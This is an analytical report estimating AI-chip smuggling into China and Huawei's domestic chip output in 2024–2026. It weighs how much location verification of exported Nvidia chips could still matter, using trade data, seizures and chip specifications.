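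The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports included a count.

Sales per dealer are harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's usual range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper bound for April to July 2025, when American rules blocked sales of the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, a single dealer sold almost $400 million in chips. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it estimates at about 18 per cent of the total. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

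Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have different sources of error. They share some evidence: five of the smaller cases appear in both, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include Super Micro's. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

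### The rise in 2025 and the shift to Blackwell

Two earlier estimates give similar numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an estimate for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published one for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The medians below come from Epoch AI's comparison.

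| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The similarity between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 2025 and Epoch AI modelled much of its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Single cases can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when news of the Super Micro indictment broke.

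By Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds in 2025, while their total computing power tripled. In 2024 about five in six were from the Hopper generation, and most of the others were A100s, an older model worth about 0.3 H100e. In 2025 about half were Blackwells. The average smuggled chip went from about 0.9 to 1.7 H100e in that one year, which is most of the 2.5-fold increase in the hypothetical case, so that case was plausible.

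Part of the increase may have been temporary. China had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and losing that supply gave buyers a new reason to smuggle chips. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports. Epoch AI does not know whether smuggling recovered afterwards and makes no forecast for 2026.

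### Diverted chips as a share of the total

ChinaTalk adds up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies. The shares here follow from its medians.

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of everything | Share without remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Diversion | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Domestic supply | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | 50% |
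| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | – |

The four add up to about 2.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk article gives nearly the same total, estimated from the computing power China's AI models need. That supports the total but does little to show how much of it is smuggled.

Epoch AI's estimate of a third is higher than ChinaTalk's 16 per cent mainly because Epoch AI leaves out remote access. Without remote access, ChinaTalk's share is 25 per cent. Most of the remaining gap comes from different estimates of smuggling. Replacing ChinaTalk's 452,000 smuggled H100e with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises ChinaTalk's share to 33 per cent without remote access, or 22 per cent with it. Epoch AI's figures also imply slightly less legal and domestic computing power, about 1.2 million H100e against ChinaTalk's 1.36 million, which brings Epoch AI's share to about 35 per cent.

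Whether to include remote access depends on the question. Chinese developers can use rented chips now, so those chips belong in the total when measuring how much verification would slow those developers down. The share without remote access is more useful for judging what China would have left in a confrontation, because the United States can try to cut off rentals, as it did in November, but cannot recall chips already in China.

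The estimated value of verification depends on which inventory is used. At the invented rates used earlier, verification would deny China about 5 per cent of its total computing power using ChinaTalk's full inventory, or about 10 per cent using Epoch AI's narrower one.

Both inventories count all the computing power China had accumulated by about the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's legal imports go back to A100s bought in 2020, while three-quarters of Epoch AI's smuggled total arrived in 2025. Diverted chips could therefore make up a larger share of the computing power China adds each year than of its existing stock.

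### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Grunewald forecast in his newsletter, The Substrate, that about 60 per cent of China's new computing power in 2026 would come from legally imported H200s and about 25 per cent from Huawei chips made in China. The remaining 15 per cent would come from smuggled chips and from Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally through intermediaries. He expected the total to equal 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000.

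A B300 has about the same peak 8-bit performance as a B200, so his total is roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). That would include about 440,000 H200s, 185,000 H100e from Huawei's Chinese production and 110,000 H100e from smuggling and illegal manufacture.

Most of the H200s did not arrive. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "very few" had shipped and called the quantity "trivial". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

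In November, Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland since the United States first allowed the sales, less than a tenth of the number in his forecast. The $2.4 billion in revenue implies more chips, 96,000 if each sold for $25,000, the price of the H100s in two of Epoch AI's cases. That is still less than a quarter of the forecast, and some of those chips may have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, because most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

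This shortfall raises smuggling's share of China's new computing power even if the volume smuggled stays the same. With 40,000 H200s instead of 440,000 and everything else as Grunewald expected, China would add about 335,000 H100e in 2026. Smuggled and illegally made chips would supply a third of that instead of 15 per cent. The trade data for 2026 suggest that his figure for smuggling was too low.

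### What the customs records show

A smuggled server often passes through customs like any other, so it can show up in trade statistics. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as possible evidence of smuggling.

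The servers in Epoch AI's larger cases cost about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's total. If the declared values were black-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at up to twice the manufacturer's prices, the gap would represent fewer chips.

Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, sometimes for innocent reasons. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. A similar mismatch could account for part of Malaysia's gap if Malaysian factories assembled servers that reached China legally through Hong Kong.

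Server prices are better evidence of what the shipments contain. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States.

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, that would buy around 27,500 servers, or 500,000 H100e. This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025 and more than four times Grunewald's allowance for smuggling and illegal manufacture. The conversion assumes that the whole sum paid for AI servers that ended up in China, but they describe "many" of the shipments, not all, as direct imports into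 China. If only half the sum did, the total would still be more than twice Grunewald's allowance.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China over the years. Its data are available only to subscribers, so the figure is hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it into as many as 1.5 million chips, but that allows only one kilowatt per chip, which leaves little for the rest of the server and the cooling. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 for each B200. On that basis, 1.5 gigawatts would support between 1.1 and 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures of 660,000 through 2025 and 500,000 for 2026 add up to 1.16 million, near the bottom of that range.

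### Large consignments and small ones

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data to trace some of the routes. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as single items in much larger contracts.

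These amounts are tiny next to the billions in the Super Micro case. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It would miss any server that a smuggler declared as something else. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another $12.2 million worth of servers labelled as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two seizures total about $25 million, well under one per cent of the trade that SemiAnalysis considers suspicious.

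Cases keep emerging. In November, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. Only three cases on Epoch AI's list involved more.

### Domestic supply and diversion side by side

Chinese chips already provide more computing power than smuggled ones, according to manufacturers' specifications. Domestic supply is twice as large as diversion in ChinaTalk's inventory, and about 1.4 times as large if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate replaces ChinaTalk's. This supports the view that verification is losing its value, because verification cannot affect the largest source of chips located in China. However, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always meet their specifications.

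Diverted chips nevertheless provide a substantial share of China's computing power. Even the lowest central estimate, 16 per cent, matches the share from all legal imports, which have since nearly stopped. The growth of diversion in 2025 is also evidence against the argument that location verification loses value as China's own chip supply grows. Huawei had been producing its main AI chips since early 2024, yet smuggled computing power still tripled the following year. This is an imperfect test, because the H20 restriction removed another source of supply at the same time. But resellers were charging up to twice the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would have paid if an equally useful Chinese chip had been available for less.

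Past volumes of diverted chips may overstate how much diversion location verification could still prevent. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If these measures last, smugglers will find fewer chips to buy in the countries they have most visibly relied on.

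Smugglers could get chips from the United States instead. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from there are already the largest source of China's smuggled chips. Huizenga's June text does not cover chips inside the United States, so a chip sold to an American buyer might have no location check when a smuggler ships it abroad.

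## How fast China's own chip output is growing

Smuggled computing power tripled in 2025, so Chinese output has to grow very fast before diversion becomes minor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, produced about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, almost 90 per cent more. The 2026 chips will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 will have 23 million H100e, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. To judge the value of verification, it is better to compare Huawei's output with the computing power smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 480,000 H100e in 2025.

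The total computing power of the chips Huawei makes is growing more slowly than their number. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.8 H100e, and the new Ascend 950 as about 0.5. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025. Of these, 653,000 would be 910Cs and nearly all the rest older 910Bs, which have one logic die instead of two. That mix comes to roughly 580,000 H100e, so the increase in computing power in 2026 is about 50 per cent. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

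### Memory and the number of chips

Epoch AI based its 2026 figure on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei could obtain, because it considers HBM the scarcest component. In the table, a 950 counts as 0.5 H100e and a 910C counts as 0.8 H100e. The 910C value is the one implied by Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
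| 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip's memory seems to resemble LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind found in phones, which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already producing in quantity at the start of 2026. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported picture of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei intends the chip for processing users' prompts, which depends less on fast memory than generating the replies does.

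The 910Cs depend on HBM stockpiled in 2024. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December that year but gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the whole stockpile at 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of it, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million, including memory lost in packages that failed. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips, at eight stacks per chip and with a fifth of packages failing. HBM smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000.

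Chinese HBM is the least certain figure in the table. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so wafers started after July add nothing to the year's output. Those two assumptions cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Huawei could make nearly a million 950DTs with Chinese memory, and the total computing power of its chip output would be about 40 per cent higher.

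Industry reports suggest that even 240,000 may be too many. CXMT had planned to launch HBM3, the generation a 950DT needs, in the first half of 2026 but had placed no orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT is still in trial production with negligible yields, but that the company tends to move from trials to mass production unusually fast.

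Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping HBM without naming a supplier. CXMT has sent samples to Huawei, but the 950 series uses memory types that Huawei calls its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. If CXMT and its smaller rival XMC supplied nothing, Huawei either produced 14 per cent less computing power than Epoch AI estimates or got the memory from abroad.

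Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese factories could produce enough logic dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. In September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

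### The foundry and the power of each chip

SMIC, the foundry that makes most of China's advanced logic dies, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, because American and allied export controls keep them out of China. These machines print very fine patterns in a single pass. SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

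A designer can make up for sparse transistors with a bigger die, but bigger dies fail more often. If defects land at random with an average of d per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is

yield = e^(−d × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The same formula would give yields of 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's, which measure about 400.

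More of the small dies also fit on a wafer. One wafer would give about 50 good dies for the 950 and 14 for the 910C, after allowing for the wasted edge. The 70 per cent is only an assumption, but the calculation helps explain why Huawei would accept a weaker chip. McGuire had already read the step backwards in Huawei's published plans as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips at scale.

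SMIC's poor yields do not yet limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At the yield in the example, the dies for all 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take around 3,500 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of that capacity. Huawei is also building its own factories. Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026) cites a report that an unnamed Chinese company has begun to make deep-ultraviolet machines. These could help SMIC add capacity, but they would not replace extreme-ultraviolet machines. For now, more HBM would let Huawei make many more chips, while a better foundry process would mainly make each chip more powerful.

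### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Much of what counts as China's domestic chip supply is only designed and assembled there. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, by ordering through a shell company called Sophgo.

Those dies would have been enough for every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, those chips needed 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or at most 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Patel and colleagues say SMIC made some of the dies in these chips, while McGuire suspects it may have made few or none. Either way, Huawei's record output in 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can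 produce.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its foreign stockpile during the year. Still, in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, 510,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends use foreign memory, and these provide 43 per cent of the computing power. The rest use Chinese memory and dies that probably come from SMIC, and their combined computing power is about 500,000 H100e.

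Location verification cannot stop this trade in parts, because a bare logic die or a stack of memory has no key to sign a challenge. The relevant safeguards are export controls on memory and foundries' checks on their customers.

Smugglers have found ways past these too. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent China non-functional chips with HBM attached. Patel and colleagues believe this stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI still counts enough smuggled memory for 80,000 chips in 2026, an estimate it bases on unusual jumps in the two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative.

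Chinese chip output in 2025 and 2026 therefore depends heavily on gaps in other export controls. If governments close those gaps, domestic supply will grow more slowly, and the same number of diverted Nvidia chips will make up a larger share of China's total supply.

### Why the estimates for Huawei differ

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from under 200,000 H100e to 1.3 million. The last column converts chips to H100e at the same rates as before, except for the figures from Erich Grunewald and Epoch AI.

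| Estimate | Chips, 2025 | Chips, 2026 | H100e, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, chips made in China | – | – | 185,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 |

The two lowest estimates count fewer kinds of chip. Grunewald left out Ascends that foreign factories made illegally, grouping them with smuggled chips instead. Patel and colleagues assumed that the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced its plans for the 950PR. In Epoch AI's estimate, the 950PR and the leftover stockpile together supply 720,000 H100e, which is more than the difference between the estimates.

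McGuire's two cases differ by a factor of two throughout. In December 2025, he described the 800,000 chips in his deliberately generous case as double the highest public estimate. But in September, SemiAnalysis had already forecast 805,000, and the market-research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025.

The US Commerce Department was further off when it predicted in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia still holds after the correction. But a factor of two matters much more for the value of verification, because it can determine whether the supply of Chinese chips roughly matches that of diverted chips or far exceeds it.

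Shipments so far fit Epoch AI's estimate best. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That is about twice what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory could support in the whole year. Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. To reach that total, it would have to ship about 60 per cent more in the second half than in the first, and its shipments rose by a similar proportion during 2025. For McGuire's median case to be right, shipments would have to fall in the second half.

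### Other designers and the share of sales

Huawei made only half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips that IDC counted in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The largest of the others are Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, and the independent designers Cambricon and Hygon. IDC gives only percentages for these four in 2026, so their chip counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages and a total market of about 2 million.

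| Designer | Chips sold in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head | 265,000 (7%) | 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 100,000 (5%) |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 (3%) | 80,000 (4%) |
| Hygon | 83,000 (2%) | 60,000 (3%) |

Cambricon sold almost as many chips in six months as in the whole of 2025. But it competes with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, so lower output at Huawei may offset some of Cambricon's growth.

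The smaller designers probably account for a smaller share of China's output of computing power than of its chip sales. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of that output at about 80 per cent, which would bring the national total for 2026 to 1.1 million H100e. But if Huawei sells half the chips, the average chip from its Chinese rivals must be only a quarter as powerful as an Ascend. That is a big gap, though it is possible, since some of them sell less powerful chips for running trained models. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's and still made up half of sales, Chinese output in 2026 would be nearly 1.8 million H100e.

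Market shares have shifted faster than Chinese production has grown. In the first half of 2026, Huawei sold about 270,000 more chips than a year earlier, while Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer. A Chinese company can gain market share because the US or Chinese government keeps a competitor out, even if China produces no more chips.

The most optimistic forecasts are for Chinese chips' share of the domestic market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that by August TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90 per cent of the market, and that the investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's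 share at 8 per cent. The same article links to a report on a draft Chinese plan for a $295 billion network of data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be made in China. That target applies to buyers and does nothing to relieve the shortage of HBM.

TrendForce's forecast for output is less surprising than its forecast for market share. It expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to rise by more than 83 per cent in 2026, slightly less than the increase in Epoch AI's count of Ascend chips. The optimists differ from IDC mostly in how many Nvidia chips they think are still arriving.

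Nobody outside IDC seems to know which chips its figure for Nvidia covers. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share in China was zero, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year. IDC does not specify the models or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100e if all of them were as weak as the H20, and 1.6 million H100e, nearly twice Huawei's output for the year, if all of them were B200s. IDC's count could include diverted chips or omit them.

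Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said in September that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in rated computing power before licensed H200 sales began. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) puts the Chinese share above half but still sees Nvidia dominating the training of the most advanced models.

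### Chinese output against diversion

Chinese output is growing faster than diversion, judging by the central estimates. If Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of Chinese computing power in both years, domestic supply rose from about 730,000 H100e in 2025 to 1.1 million in 2026. Diversion rose from 480,000 to about 500,000, if all the suspicious trade SemiAnalysis identified for 2026 was in AI servers that reached China. Chinese chips therefore added about 1.5 times as much computing power as smuggled ones in 2025 and 2.2 times in 2026.

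This supports the first premise of the argument that verification is losing value. But smuggling still supplies about 30 per cent of China's new computing power in 2026. It adds 500,000 H100e, compared with 1.1 million from Chinese designers and 40,000 from licensed H200s. Grunewald's forecast implied a similar share, one third, because his figures for Huawei and smuggling were both too low and the errors largely offset each other.

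Diversion's share falls considerably under less favourable assumptions. If only half of the suspicious trade reached China, the share would be 18 per cent. If the smaller Chinese designers' chips were also as powerful as Huawei's, it would be about 12 per cent. Counting the weaker chips that Nvidia exports legally and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower these shares further. The estimates also assume that Chinese chips run at their rated speed, which overstates their computing power if their software wastes more of it than Western chips' software does.

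The balance between Chinese-designed and diverted chips is shifting more slowly in China's total stock than in its yearly additions. A year's output of 1.1 million H100e would more than double the stock of Chinese-designed chips that ChinaTalk counted there at the end of 2025. But diverted chips have also been accumulating, so the total computing power of Chinese-designed chips will rise only from about 1.4 times that of diverted chips to about 1.7 times by the end of 2026.

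## Whether Chinese chips can do the work of diverted Nvidia chips

Adding up computing power in H100e treats Huawei chips and smuggled Nvidia chips as interchangeable when their rated arithmetic performance matches. In practice, a buyer who loses an Nvidia server needs about two to ten Huawei chips to replace each Nvidia chip, depending on the job, and possibly more if the software is poor.

### The chips on paper

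The figures below for power and the H100's price come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The rest come from Epoch AI. The B300 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that smugglers commonly sell in China. Huawei's two Ascend 950 chips have the same logic dies but different memory.

| | B300 | H100 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
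| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 13,500 | not supported | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | about 4,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 80 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory speed | 8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Power of the chip alone | 1,200 W | 700 W | – | – |
| Price | $40,000 | $44,000 at launch | $20,000 (assumed) | – |

The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per second as either Ascend and reads its memory twice as fast as the 950DT. In 8-bit arithmetic it is only about 4.5 times as fast, because Nvidia gave the B300 unusually fast 4-bit circuits. Developers can run many trained models in 4-bit, but DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit, so the 8-bit ratio is the fairer comparison for training.

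Huawei has not announced a price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI guesses $20,000. If that guess is right, a dollar spent on B300s at Nvidia's price buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on 950DTs, but the same memory bandwidth.

The comparison also depends on which Nvidia chips were smuggled. About half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells like the B300, and most of the others were from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as a 950DT, but the 950DT has more memory and reads it about 20 per cent faster, so it would be slightly better than an H100 for some jobs.

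### Why the exchange rate depends on the job

A chip can do arithmetic and read its memory at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory speed)

Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, and fits on one chip. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion operations. In decode, the stage that generates the response, the chip also has to read all 50 gigabytes of parameters to produce a token. If it is serving 200 users at once, it can read the parameters once and generate a token for each user, but it has to do the arithmetic 200 times. In prefill, the stage that handles the user's prompt, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic takes up nearly all the time.

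| Job | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate one token for one user | 6.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 31 ms |
| Generate one token for each of 200 users | 6.3 ms | 20 ms | 31 ms |
| Read a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.22 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

In decode with one user, memory speed limits both the B300 and the 950DT, and two 950DTs do the work of one B300. With 200 users, the 950DT reaches its compute limit before the B300 does, and matching one B300 takes 3.2 950DTs. In prefill, it takes 4.5. The 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor chip for decode but doesn't slow it down in prefill.

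This calculation simplifies real systems. The chip also has to read the stored data for each conversation (the KV cache), which pushes decode back towards being limited by memory, and large models have to be spread over many chips.

Huawei's chips are at their greatest disadvantage in training. The chips process huge batches of text, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast training can run. They also have to exchange results after every step before any of them can continue, so slow links and breakdowns hold up the entire cluster. The disadvantage is smaller when serving users, because one group of chips can fail without stopping the others.

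Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, modelled how Huawei's chips perform in practice compared with the GB300, which combines B300s with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. The table also includes the ratios from the specifications.

| Job | Ascend 950DTs per B300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decode limited by memory | 2 | specifications |
| Serving many users | about 3 | Cunningham's model |
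| Reading prompts | 4.5 to 6.75 | specifications |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 | Cunningham's model |

Huawei's chips therefore substitute best for diverted Nvidia chips when a company is generating text with a finished model, and worst when it is training a new one. The figures for serving and training are modelled estimates, because nobody has published a benchmark that runs the same job on Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's GB300. In an early test by DeepSeek, the older Ascend 910C delivered about 60 per cent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100.

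Cunningham's training ratio is about twice the ratio of rated 8-bit arithmetic speeds, so in his model an Ascend does only about half as much training per unit of rated speed as a GB300. Software and the links between chips account for most of that difference, and Huawei is working on both.

### Linking 384 chips into one system

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough for them to work as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for the switches that connect them.

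*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's NVL72. The CloudMatrix performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, almost twice as many as the NVL72, and has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the total memory speed. However, it uses 4.1 times as much electricity, or 2.5 times as much per operation and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory speed.

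Patel and colleagues don't think the electricity matters much in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole American grid. Reliability may be harder to achieve. Copper cables work only over short distances, so Huawei has to connect its racks with optical fibre, and each system needs 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals into light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s, then abandoned it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

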